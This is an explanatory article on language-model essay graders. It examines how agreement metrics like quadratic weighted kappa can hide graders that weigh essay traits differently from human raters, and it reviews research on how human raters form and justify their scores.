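# When language-model graders match human essay scores for different reasons

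## How are essays scored, and what counts as a reason for a score?

Automated essay scoring is the use of software to score student writing. The field dates from the early 1960s, and its programs now help score large examinations such as the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), which universities use in admissions. In the past few years, researchers have turned to large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and reply to written instructions. A language model can score essays without first training on essays that people have scored. It can also write a justification, which is a written explanation of the score.

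Researchers usually judge a language-model grader by score agreement, which is how closely its scores match those of trained human raters over a set of essays. Agreement doesn't show which features of the essays produced the scores. If the essays with correct spelling are also the ones with good arguments, a grader that responds to spelling will match one that responds to arguments.

### Raters, rubrics and essay collections

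Human raters work from a rubric, a written guide to what each score means. They give an essay one overall score under a holistic rubric, and separate scores for several qualities, called traits, under an analytic rubric. *DREsS* (Yoo, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses three traits, content, organization and language, for the English essays of university students in South Korea. A top content score requires relevant, well-developed paragraphs with strong reasons and examples. Organization concerns how easily a reader can follow the argument, and language covers vocabulary, grammar, spelling and punctuation. A rater who likes an essay's argument but not its grammar can record both opinions on this rubric, whereas a holistic rubric combines them into a single number.

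Trait names vary across essay collections, and the same name can have different definitions. Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues, in *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs*, reviewed 46 studies that used language models to score argumentative essays, and counted 82 different trait names in the 29 essay collections those studies used. Nine of the collections have a "content" trait. In one of these, content means complete arguments that stay on the topic; in another, the arguments must also be clear and include supporting details.

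Exams often use two raters per essay because raters get tired, misread things and make careless mistakes. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, models a rater's score as the essay's true score plus a random error. If the two raters' errors are independent and equally variable, averaging their scores halves the error variance. Averaging does much less to reduce a bias that both raters share.

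A second score also exposes disagreement, and testing organisations have rules for dealing with it. *TOEFL11* (Blanchard, Tetreault and colleagues, 2013) describes the rules for the TOEFL essays in its collection, which raters scored from 1 to 5. If the two scores are within a point of each other, the essay gets their average. Otherwise a third rater reads it. For example, if the first two raters give 2 and 4 and the third gives 5, the rule discards the 2 as an outlier and the essay gets 4.5. The rule uses only the scores, so the first rater's reasons for giving a 2 don't affect the result.

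Crossley, Tian and colleagues, in *The English Language Learner Insight, Proficiency and Skills Evaluation (ELLIPSE) Corpus*, instead had raters discuss any essay on which their scores differed by more than a point. The 26 raters had practised together until they reached an acceptable level of agreement, but a statistical analysis still separated them into 13 levels of severity, meaning a rater's general tendency to score low or high.

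Some collections use only one rater's score for each essay. In DREsS, the student's own instructor scored each essay. When other experts rescored 227 of them, agreement was only 0.193 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But unweighted kappa treats a half-point difference as complete disagreement, and the DREsS scale has nine levels, so the raters may have been closer than the figure suggests.

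Research on automated scoring relies heavily on a few shared collections of essays. The most used is ASAP, from the Hewlett Foundation's 2012 competition, the Automated Student Assessment Prize. *ASAP++* (Mathias and Bhattacharyya, 2018) later added scores for individual traits to the ASAP essays.

| Collection | Essays and writers | Human scores |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP | Eight writing tasks with 723 to 1,805 essays each, from US students in grades 7 to 10 | Two raters; one overall score on six tasks, trait scores on the other two |
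| ASAP++ | The ASAP essays from the six tasks that had only an overall score | Traits such as content, word choice and organization, mostly from one annotator |
| ASAP 2.0 | 24,728 persuasive essays about source texts, from US students in grades 6 to 10 | One overall score, 1 to 6 |
| TOEFL11 | 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, from speakers of 11 first languages | Low, medium or high |
| ELLIPSE | 6,482 essays from English learners in US grades 8 to 12 | Two raters; an overall score and six language traits (cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar, conventions), 1 to 5 |
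| DREsS | 2,279 new essays from undergraduates in South Korea, plus rescaled older essays and synthetic ones | One instructor per new essay; content, organization and language, 1 to 5 in half points |

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of essays to which two graders give the same score. It doesn't correct for chance, so two graders who both give mostly 3s will often agree whatever the essays are like. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit. It can be high even when one grader's scores are always several points above the other's, as Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015) point out in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*.

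The usual measure in essay scoring is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance and penalises a mismatch by the square of its size:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\text{average penalty observed}}{\text{average penalty expected by chance}}, \qquad \text{penalty} = \left(\frac{i-j}{k-1}\right)^2$$

Here *i* and *j* are the two graders' scores for an essay, and *k* is the number of score levels. The penalty expected by chance is the average if each grader's mix of scores stayed the same but the two graders' scores were unrelated. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

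Take six essays on a six-point scale, with one human rater and two automated graders:

| Essay | Human rater | Uneven grader | Harsh grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

With six levels, a one-point miss has a penalty of 1/25, or 0.04, and a two-point miss 0.16. The uneven grader misses two of the six essays by one point, so the top of the fraction is 2/6 × 0.04 = 0.0133. The bottom comes from pairing each of the human rater's six scores with each of the uneven grader's six. The squared differences over those 36 pairs add up to 66, so the bottom is 66/(36 × 25) = 0.0733. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.0133/0.0733, or 0.82.

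The harsh grader scores every essay one point low. The numerator is now 0.04. The squared differences over the 36 pairs add up to 102, which makes the denominator 0.1133, so QWK is 0.65.

Yet the harsh grader ranks the essays exactly as the human rater does. Its Pearson correlation is a perfect 1, against 0.82 for the uneven grader, and its exact agreement is zero, against 67%. An approximation that Uto uses makes the relation plain:

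$$\text{QWK} \approx r \times \frac{2st}{s^2+t^2+d^2}$$

where *r* is the Pearson correlation, *s* and *t* are the two graders' standard deviations and *d* is the gap between their mean scores. For the harsh grader *r* is 1, but the one-point gap between the means shrinks the second factor to 1.83/2.83, which is 0.65 again. According to Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, a common rule accepts an automated scorer for use alongside human raters only if its QWK is at least 0.70. The harsh grader would fail, although adding a point to each of its scores would make it perfect.

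QWK also depends on how spread out the scores are. In an example from Doewes and colleagues, one rater gives three essays 1, 2 and 3 while the other gives them 2, 1 and 3, and QWK is 0.50. If both raters give the third essay a 4 instead, QWK rises to 0.78, even though their disagreements on the first two essays haven't changed. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, found that small data sets and lopsided score distributions can also make QWK unstable or misleading. QWKs from different collections are therefore hard to compare, and it helps to know how closely human raters agree on the same essays. Uto calculated an average QWK between two human raters of 0.754 on ASAP, but only 0.501 on the ELLIPSE traits.

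### From counted features to written prompts

Early scoring engines, of which Project Essay Grade is the best known, measured features chosen by their designers, such as essay length, sentence complexity and variety of vocabulary. A regression then found the weights that best reproduced human scores. This could work well by the usual measures. *An evaluation of automated scoring of NAPLAN persuasive writing*, which concerns Australia's national school tests, reports that Project Essay Grade's scores were equivalent to human readers' on all ten criteria of the writing rubric. Anyone interested in the reasons for such an engine's scores can inspect the features and their weights.

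In the 2010s researchers moved to neural networks, which learn their own features. A standard method is to fine-tune BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, by continuing its training on human-scored essays until its predictions come close to the human scores. *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques* (2026) describes a version in which the network outputs a number between 0 and 1, which the software converts to the original scale and rounds to the nearest valid score. Uto's BERT scorer reached an average QWK of 0.752 on ASAP, about the same as the agreement between two human raters. The comparison slightly favors the scorer, because its target was the two raters' combined score, which is less noisy than either rater's alone. Since the network is trained only to predict the score, it can use any feature that helps, whether or not the rubric mentions it.

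A general-purpose language model needs only a prompt to score an essay. The prompt typically contains the writing task, the rubric and the student's essay, with a request for a score and perhaps a few sentences of explanation. Its wording affects the scores. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, a model Meta released in 2024, on ASAP 2.0. When the prompt gave only the six-point scale, the model scored essays 0.39 points below the human raters on average, and its QWK was 0.53. With the full rubric, the shortfall was 0.05 points and QWK was 0.60.

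In May and June 2024, Yoo and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to score essays and give feedback supporting the scores. Its QWK on the total score was 0.290, about the same as without the feedback request (0.304) and far below that of their best fine-tuned BERT model (0.685). Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o.

Favero and colleagues reviewed 46 studies, all of which put a rubric in the prompt. Twenty-one also asked for a rationale or feedback. Twenty-four reported quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement between scores, but only ten looked closely at what the models had written.

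### Scores, stated reasons and operative reasons

Consider an invented essay by a fifteen-year-old:

> Our school should start at nine instead of eight. Teenagers fall asleep late, so an early bell makes them lose an hour of sleep and most of first period. Some parents say a later start would clash with their jobs. The library already opens at seven, and students who arrive early could wait there.

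Two graders give an essay 4 out of 6, so their score agreement on it is perfect. The argument grader chose 4 because the writer makes a claim, supports it and answers an objection, while the grammar grader chose it because the sentences contain no errors.

If every sentence in the essay has a grammar mistake ("Teenagers falls asleep late") but the argument stays the same, the argument grader still gives it a 4, while the grammar grader's score drops to 2. If the grammar stays clean but four unconnected remarks about the school day replace the argument, only the argument grader's score falls. The features that actually change a grader's score in this way are its operative reasons. A grader usually has several, with unequal weight.

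Stated reasons are the ones given in the justification. The grammar grader might write, "Clear position, and the writer deals well with an objection." This describes the essay accurately, and a teacher would find nothing wrong with it, but the grader gave the 4 because of the grammar. A justification is faithful when its stated reasons are the operative ones, so this one is unfaithful, even though a good rater would give the same score. The same distinction applies to human raters, who can also settle on a number first and find words for it afterwards.

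Whether grammar is a bad reason for a score depends on the construct, the ability that the test is meant to measure. Grammar scores in ELLIPSE, a collection of essays for measuring English proficiency, should depend on grammar, but relying on grammar would be a fault in a test of argument.

A correlation between a feature and the scores doesn't show that the feature was a reason for the scores either. Kucia and colleagues found that on ASAP 2.0, human scores correlate with word count at 0.71, and those of Llama 3.1 70B at 0.47. They take this as a sign that human raters confuse length with quality more than the model does. That may be so, but students with more to say also write more, so raters who cared only about the development of ideas would produce a correlation too. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to lengthen essays without improving them and see whether the scores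 went up.

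## How can scores match when the reasons differ, and when does that matter?

How closely two graders with different priorities agree depends on both the graders and the essays, and simple algebra can separate the two effects.

### Two graders with opposite priorities

Treat each grader's score as a weighted sum of an essay's traits. Let *x* be the list of trait values, each in standard deviations above or below the average essay, and let *w* and *v* be the two graders' weights. The scores are then *w′x* and *v′x*. If Σ is the table of correlations between the traits, the scores have covariance *w′Σv* and variances *w′Σw* and *v′Σv*, so the correlation between them is

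$$r = \frac{w'\Sigma v}{\sqrt{w'\Sigma w \cdot v'\Sigma v}}$$

Suppose there are only two traits, content (*C*) and language (*L*). The human rater's score is 0.8*C* + 0.2*L*, and the model's is 0.2*C* + 0.8*L*. If the traits correlate at ρ, the formula becomes

$$r = \frac{0.32 + 0.68\rho}{0.68 + 0.32\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.7, this is 0.796/0.904, or 0.88. With ρ = 0, it is 0.32/0.68, or 0.47. The graders' weights are the same in both cases, which differ only in how often good content and good language occur in the same essay.

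Graders with nothing in common can agree too. If the human looks only at content and the model only at language, their scores correlate at ρ itself. If each grader averages five traits, none of which the other grader uses, the correlation is higher still:

| Correlation between traits | Weights of 80/20 and 20/80 | One trait each, no overlap | Five traits each, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
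| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, credits Wilks with a 1938 proof that if there are enough predictors, and they correlate positively, almost any weights will give the same predictions. Wainer concluded that someone interested "solely in prediction" can usually give every predictor the same weight. The same result makes it hard to infer a grader's weights from its scores, because many different sets of weights fit the scores about equally well.

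The two graders in the example differ by 0.6 × (*C* − *L*), so they disagree only about essays that are better on one trait than on the other:

| Essay | *C* | *L* | Human | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good on both traits | +1 | +1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strong content, weak language | +2 | −1 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Weak content, strong language | −1 | +2 | −0.4 | 1.4 |

If the traits follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.7, the human places the second essay above 93% of all essays, and the model places it above only 34%. Fewer than one essay in 10,000 is this lopsided. But the two scores differ by at least 0.9, half the gap in the table, on about one essay in 19.

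### Coarse scales and noisy raters

Most essay scales have only a few levels, and rounding hides some of the disagreement. If we add 3 to every score in the example and round to a whole number from 1 to 6, the spread of scores is close to that of ASAP 2.0. The second essay's scores become 4.4 and 2.6, which round to 4 and 3. Under the TOEFL rule from the previous section, two scores a point apart are averaged, so nobody would look at this essay again.

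Over all essays, the two graders would now give the same score about 63% of the time and differ by at most one point more than 99% of the time. Their QWK would be about 0.81. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) repeats the convention that anything above 0.80 is strong agreement.

Agreement within a point is an especially weak test. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) tested 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 1,000 ASAP 2.0 essays. The models came within a point of the human score on 82% to 95% of the essays. But human raters gave 85% of those essays a 2, 3 or 4, so a grader that gave every essay a 3 would have come within a point on 85%, with a QWK of zero.

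So far the human rater in the example has made no random errors, but real raters make many. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues at ETS, 2023) uses a standard correction for this. An essay's true score is the average it would get from a very large number of raters. A machine's correlation with one rater equals its correlation with the true score, multiplied by the square root of the correlation between two raters. If two human raters correlate at 0.75, the model in the example correlates with a single human rater at 0.88 × √0.75, or 0.76. The model therefore matches a human rater as well as a second human would, even though the second human shares the first one's priorities and the model reverses them.

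The usual thresholds wouldn't catch this model either. Casabianca and colleagues trace them to a 2012 paper, Williamson, Xi and Breyer's *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. An automated scorer should have a QWK or correlation of at least 0.70, a QWK less than 0.10 below the human–human figure, and a mean score within 0.15 standard deviations of the human mean. With noisy raters and whole-number scores, the example's model has a QWK of about 0.73 and no difference in means, so it meets all three criteria. The 0.70 minimum was chosen because it corresponds to roughly half the variance in the scores, so the other half can come from something else.

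### Length as a stand-in for development

A shortcut is a feature that tends to go with good work and that a grader uses in place of the quality the rubric specifies. Essay length is an obvious candidate, since a grader could count words instead of judging development. Designers sometimes use such features on purpose. In one case study in ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, the scoring engine's features include response length, to account for detail and elaboration.

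Rangel and Davalos tested how well length alone could predict human scores. They took 100 essays with human scores, found the word counts that best separated one score level from the next, and used these cut-offs to score the remaining 900. Agreement with the human scores (QWK) averaged 0.688 over 40 random splits. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had reached only 0.604 with the rubric and the full text. The comparison favors length because the word-count rule was fitted to 100 human scores and the model was given none. But when the researchers used 100 human scores to adjust the average of the three best models, QWK was still only 0.621. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher, at 0.748, but on just 50 essays, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.85.

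When Rangel and Davalos combined the three models' average with essay length, QWK rose to 0.758, slightly above the 0.745 reported for two human raters on this collection. In the version of the formula printed in the paper, doubling an essay's length adds almost a point to its score (1.39 × ln 2 = 0.96), regardless of content. A school choosing a scorer by QWK would choose this one. But they advise against using length for consequential decisions, and suggest that models that give length less weight may be closer to what the rubric describes.

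Shortcuts also fail when the essays change. The researchers fitted the word-count rule on six of the seven writing tasks and applied it to the one left out. QWK averaged 0.67 but was 0.49 for the essays on car-free cities, which were the longest. In the earlier formula, this is a change in Σ while the rule's weights stay the same.

### Low agreement without different reasons

Low agreement is not good evidence of different reasons either. The harsh grader in the previous section had a QWK of only 0.65 because it scored every essay a point low. Casabianca and colleagues study a measure that separates the sources of error, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). It compares a machine's errors in predicting the true scores with the errors from simply guessing the average every time:

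$$\text{PRMSE} = r^2 - r^2(1-\gamma)^2 - \delta^2$$

Here *r* is the correlation between the machine's scores and the true scores, and δ is the gap between their means, in standard deviations of the true scores. The ratio γ is the spread of the machine's scores divided by the spread that would give the best predictions. A perfect predictor has a PRMSE of 1.

If the human's scores are treated as the true ones, the harsh grader has a perfect *r* and the ideal spread, but its δ² is 1.09, so its PRMSE is −0.09, slightly worse than giving every essay the average score. The model that grades mainly on language gets 0.76. By this measure, a grader with the human's priorities looks far worse than one with the opposite priorities. Shifting or stretching the scores afterwards can easily correct severity, but it doesn't change the correlation. Casabianca and colleagues connect the correlation, rather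 than the mean or spread, to the risk that a machine is measuring the wrong thing.

Current models vary a lot in how severely they grade. In the tests by Rangel and Davalos, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored essays 0.49 points below the human raters on average, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.28 points above. All 18 models also bunched their scores in the middle. Essays that humans had given a 6 received an average of 4.00.

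Rangel and Davalos conclude that the models' main problem is calibration, meaning how they use the scale, but their results only partly support this. The median model's scores had 62% of the spread of the human scores. By the approximation from the previous section, a model with that spread and the same mean as the human scores would still reach a QWK of about 0.90 if it put the essays in the same order as the human scores. The median QWK was 0.48, and the median rank correlation with human scores was 0.53, so the models also order the essays differently. Most of the improvement from the combined method came from adding length rather than from adjusting the scale.

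A model may rank essays differently from human markers even when it scores them for the same reasons, because the human scores may be mostly noise. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of just 0.054 between pairs of human markers on physics essays. No model could match such markers closely, whatever it looked for. When the researchers added example essays to the prompt, the models' scores bunched together and their average moved toward the human average. This brought them closer to the human scores, but rank agreement stayed at about zero.

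### Do the reasons matter if the scores are right?

One view is that a test needs only accurate scores. The Center for Assessment, a US non-profit that advises states on testing, leans this way in *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring*. It argues that machine scores aren't invalid just because machines miss some nuances of writing, and points out that machines match or beat human raters on grammar, mechanics and usage.

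In the worked example, a state that wants the average score of all its students can use either grader, because the differences between the graders' scores cancel as long as content and language are equally strong on average. An odd essay score also matters less when the essay is a small part of a test, like the item that Casabianca and colleagues studied, which was worth 2 points out of 43.

Which score is accurate depends on what the test is meant to measure, and validity theory starts from that question. For the essay with strong content and weak language, the human's 1.4 is the better score in a test of argument, but the model's −0.4 might be better in a test of English.

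The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from scores, and that both evidence and theory must support those conclusions. He wrote that a test can go wrong by leaving out part of the construct or by letting something outside the construct affect the scores. In a test of argument, the example's model does both, since it gives content too little weight and language too much. The omission can also start with the rubric. Favero and colleagues found that the traits in argumentative essay collections mostly concern rhetoric and language, and few concern the quality of the reasoning, so a grader could follow such a rubric perfectly and still miss much of what makes an argument good.

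Michael Kane's approach, from the 1990s onward, is to write out the steps that lead from a student's performance to a decision and check each one. Human–machine agreement bears mainly on the step from essay to score. It provides little evidence about whether the student would do as well on another task, or whether the score predicts writing outside the exam. Bennett and Bejar (1997), in *Validity and Automated Scoring*, similarly wanted a theoretical rationale for the design of scoring software, as well as evidence about how its scores relate to other scores.

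Critics of the scores-only view also have practical arguments, and these don't all come out equally well in the worked example.

**Atypical writers.** If 100,000 students take the test, the two graders' scores will differ by at least 0.9 for about 5,000 of them. Human raters also make mistakes this large, but a second human rater will often correct a random mistake. The model's error comes from its weights, so it recurs every time the model grades the same kind of student.

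A model's average score can be close to the human average even when the model scores a small group much lower than the human does. For example, it might score recent immigrants 0.6 points lower if their language is, on average, one standard deviation behind their content. If they make up 5% of the test takers and the two averages are equal for everyone else, the overall means differ by only 0.03, well inside the usual limit. This is a serious problem, but people can find it without knowing the model's reasons by comparing scores within the group, provided that someone thinks to check that group and has enough of its essays.

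Comparing scores is less helpful when students write to the grader. Suppose students learn that polished sentences raise their scores, and one standard deviation of extra polish adds 0.8 to the model's score and 0.2 to the human's. As students put their effort into polish, language and content become less correlated, and the agreement between the graders falls from 0.88 toward 0.47. A study of essays from before the change would not have shown this drop, but someone who knew how the model weights language and content could have predicted it.

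Graders can agree perfectly on scores and still give different feedback. An essay one standard deviation below average on both content and language gets −1 from both graders, but the human's score comes mostly from the weak content and the model's mostly from the weak language. If their advice reflects their scoring, the human will tell the student to work on her argument and the model will tell her to work on her grammar. If she follows the model's advice and then takes an exam with human raters, she'll gain a quarter of what she would have gained by improving her argument by the same amount.

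**Appeals.** A human can rescore the essay without knowing the model's reasons, which makes this argument weaker than it looks. But a student has to suspect a mistake before appealing, and on a six-point scale even the very lopsided essay was only one point off. *Responsible AI for Measurement and Learning* (Johnson, 2025), which sets out ETS's principles, says that people affected by an automated decision should have access to a clear explanation of it. A new score from a second rater wouldn't provide one.

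### What testing programmes ask for beyond agreement

Williamson and colleagues treat agreement as one of five kinds of evidence. The other four are whether the scoring method suits the purpose of the test, how the scores relate to independent measures, whether the results hold across tasks and test forms, and how the scoring affects test takers as a whole and in subgroups.

Independent measures could show that the model in the worked example grades for different reasons than the human. Suppose the same students take a separate test that measures content perfectly. The human's essay scores would correlate with it at 0.99, and the model's at 0.80. But a course grade that depended equally on content and language would correlate equally with both graders' scores, so it would not reveal that they weigh content and language differently.

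ETS's guidelines for scoring written and spoken answers recommend such comparisons. When no good outside measure exists, they give more weight to expert checks of the ratings against the rubric and the construct. They also recommend that test developers study how human raters reach their decisions, for example by having them think aloud while they score. The guidelines also call for including unusual answers among the examples used in rater training. The worked example suggests that graders with different priorities will disagree on such answers.

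In *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System*, Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis (2025) tested software that scores an academic English exam. The software combines a fine-tuned BERT model with measures of readability, vocabulary and syntax. On two tasks by 2,394 test takers, its total scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the final human scores. The software and human scores differed enough to need review on only about 1.5% of essays, compared with roughly 10% when two humans mark the same essay. This comparison favours the software, because the human scores had already been moderated, which removes some of the disagreement.

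The correlation was 0.81 for task fulfilment, one of the exam's four criteria, and lowest for organisation and coherence, at 0.75 and 0.76. Coniam and colleagues take the 0.81 as a sign that the software can judge whether an answer is relevant to the task. They may be right, but the correlation would also be high if the software responds to grammar and students who answer the question well tend to have good grammar.

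Coniam and colleagues don't present these results as a complete validation. They plan to compare the software with several independent raters, then check its scores for different groups of test takers. These studies should give a better estimate of human disagreement and may uncover unfairness to particular groups. As described, neither study would separate task fulfilment from grammar. That would require essays that differ in one but not the other.

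## Do human raters give the same score for the same reasons?

In the worked example, the human rater gave content four times the weight of language, and the model did the reverse. But real raters don't all use the same weights. So a difference between a model's reasons and one rater's reasons means little until we know how much raters' reasons differ from each other.

### Fifty-three readers and five schools of thought

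For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers grade the same 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers gave them no criteria, to see how educated people grade when nobody tells them what to look for.

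No paper received fewer than five different grades, and 94% received seven, eight or all nine. Part of this spread comes from the large number of readers. Even if the readers had correlated at 0.75 and the grades had a standard deviation of 2, an average paper would still have received five or six different grades. The correlation between readers is more informative, and its median was only 0.31.

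More than half the variation in grades was random or peculiar to one reader. In the rest, Diederich, French and Carlton found substantial agreement about which papers were good, and systematic differences between groups of readers. They used factor analysis to find readers whose grades rose and fell together, and identified five such groups, or "schools of thought". Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so the groups didn't simply follow profession.

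The readers also wrote comments on the papers. According to a summary in *Validity of Comparative Judgment Scores* (2022), all five groups commented on clarity, coherence and reasoning, but differed in what else they stressed. One group cared most about ideas and another about organization and spelling. A third looked for style, interest and sincerity, while the remaining two concentrated on errors and on the choice and arrangement of words. Because the readers were grouped by the grades they gave, these differences suggest that the comments were related to what influenced the grades, at least on average across a group.

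The 1961 study's count of five groupings is less certain. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, studied fewer readers and essays (20 and 38). They also found considerable general agreement, but only three weak groupings, which they thought might be due to chance. Later scholars criticised the 1961 study for reducing readers' judgments to a few factors. Haswell had been one of these critics but, as he writes in *Paul B. Diederich?* (2014), came to think that Diederich meant the categories as a common vocabulary for teachers who disagreed about a paper.

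### Rater types among teachers and examiners

Diederich and colleagues chose readers who were likely to disagree. Researchers have since found types of rater among people who teach or assess writing for a living, although they have often relied on what raters say they value. Thomas Eckes (2008) asked 64 experienced raters how important they considered each of nine criteria. In *Validity of Comparative Judgment Scores*, 64 assessors, about a third of them student teachers, compared pairs of argumentative essays by Flemish students, chose the better essay in each pair, and briefly explained their choice.

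| Study | Basis for the groups | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Diederich and colleagues | Grades, then described from comments | Ideas; form; style and sincerity; errors; wording |
| Eckes (2008) | Stated importance of nine criteria | Syntax; correctness; structure; fluency; less weight on fluency; less weight on argument |
| *Validity of Comparative Judgment Scores* | Explanations of 2,599 comparisons | Narrow focus; broad focus; use of sources; language |

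The four rater types in the Flemish study overlapped a lot. Raters of all four types mostly mentioned argumentation and organization, which came up in 57% and 56% of the comparisons. Language use came up in 23%, and grammar and other conventions in 19%. A rater's type only partly explained which qualities the rater mentioned.

Raters' reasons also vary with the quality of the essays. In a 2019 study by Humphry and Heldsinger, assessors more often ticked sentence structure, spelling and grammar as grounds for their choice when comparing weak texts, and qualities such as the writer's awareness of the audience when comparing better ones. The worked example assumed that each rater has a single set of weights, but even one rater's weights may change with the quality of the essay.

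The evidence is mixed on whether raters' stated priorities carry over into scoring. In a 2012 follow-up, Eckes found that a rater's type was related to how severely the rater scored particular criteria. Schaefer (2016) sorted 40 relatively untrained English teachers into three types, but couldn't confirm that the teachers scored according to the qualities they said they valued.

### What trained raters think about while scoring

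In *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, Lumley (2002) asked four raters to think aloud as they scored 24 texts from an English test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions. They scored each text from 0 to 5 on four criteria. Correlations between their scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.91, and 89% of their 3,747 comments concerned features named in the rating scale. By both measures, the raters seemed to be applying the same rubric in the same way.

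The difficult texts told a different story. One task asked candidates to describe a house they would like to win in a competition, and two of them instead explained why they should win it. The raters reacted as follows on the criterion that covers relevance and clarity:

| Rater | Shorter text | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irrelevant; scored 1 | Irrelevant; scored 1 |
| 2 | Irrelevant; scored 2 | Doubtful relevance, but longer; scored 3 |
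| 3 | No problem with relevance; concerned about clarity | No problem with relevance; concerned about clarity |
| 4 | No problem with relevance | Irrelevant; scored 2 |

During training, the test's developers had given the raters notes and examples that encouraged them to judge relevance leniently, and Rater 2 consulted the notes before deciding.

Rater 3 had trouble scoring another text, which was appropriate but very short. The scale had no criterion for length or quantity of ideas. She considered a 4 for task fulfilment and said, "I don't know why I wouldn't give it a four." After trying to take marks off under several criteria, she lowered the score for presentation because of "a couple of spelling errors". A student who saw only that explanation would work on spelling, although the rater's real complaint was that there wasn't enough in the text.

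Lumley concluded that raters form an intuitive impression and then use the scale's wording to justify a score. He deliberately chose texts with surprising scores, so raters probably struggle less often in ordinary scoring. He also cites a 1991 study by Vaughan, who had raters of second-language essays describe their thinking as they scored. Vaughan found that when an essay didn't fit the criteria, raters fell back on "their own styles of judging essays".

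### How far does training narrow the differences?

Training makes scores agree more closely. In studies from 1994, which Lumley reviews, Weigle attributed the improvement to raters gaining a more similar understanding of the scale's terms and levels. In a statewide writing assessment, Raczynski (2014) trained 66 raters and compared their scores on 50 essays with experts' scores. More than 99% were identical or within a point, though agreement within a point is a weak test on a short scale, as the previous section showed.

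The difference between the correlation of 0.31 in 1961 and Lumley's 0.71 to 0.91 may not be due to training. Lumley picked his four raters from a pool of 65 for their experience and reliability. They all had postgraduate qualifications in teaching English as a second language and at least ten years in the classroom, so they might have agreed fairly well without training. Raters with different priorities can also produce correlations in that range, as the worked example showed.

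Raters can also differ in severity even after training, as the ELLIPSE raters did. In *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, Eckes found that raters for a test of German as a foreign language also differed strongly in severity, although each was fairly consistent.

Raters can also agree on a total score while disagreeing about its parts. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed scores that three students of Korean language and literature gave to 30 essays on 16 criteria. The intraclass correlation for the average of the three students' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.821 for the total but 0.405 for creativity of content and 0.231 for natural phrasing.

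Language models from 2024 and earlier, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, wrote 24 of the essays, and these averaged 18 points more than the six by students. Such a large gap makes it easier for readers to agree on totals. The readers had also helped to write the rubric, so they probably had a better shared understanding of it than most raters do.

### Do raters' comments show what moved their scores?

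Lumley could see Rater 3 looking for a reason because the rater was thinking aloud. Normally a rater leaves only the final comment, and may sincerely believe it. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often can't report accurately what drove their judgments, and instead construct a plausible explanation afterwards.

*The effect of manipulating features of examinees' scripts on their perceived quality* points out that examiners are unlikely to admit that something obviously invalid, such as handwriting, influenced them. They may also give vague reasons, like "depth of understanding", and a list of reasons doesn't show how much each one affected the score.

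Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, tried to check human explanations using grading records alone. The 400 records came from 10 tutors, who read 100 stories by secondary school students and gave each a mark out of 40. Each record contains scores on ten criteria, written comments, and passages cited as evidence for particular criteria. The researchers built a formula that reconstructs a mark from the criterion scores and cited passages. They report that removing the scores changed the reconstructed mark substantially, while removing the passages hardly changed it. They suggest that tutors may therefore cite passages mainly to justify marks they have already decided on.

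The formula makes this result almost inevitable. For each criterion *r*, it takes the tutor's score *m* as a share of the maximum *M*, and averages that share over the *n* cited passages:

$$p_r = \frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{i=1}^{n_r}\frac{m_r}{M_r} = \frac{m_r}{M_r} \quad \text{if } n_r \geq 1, \qquad p_r = 0 \quad \text{if } n_r = 0$$

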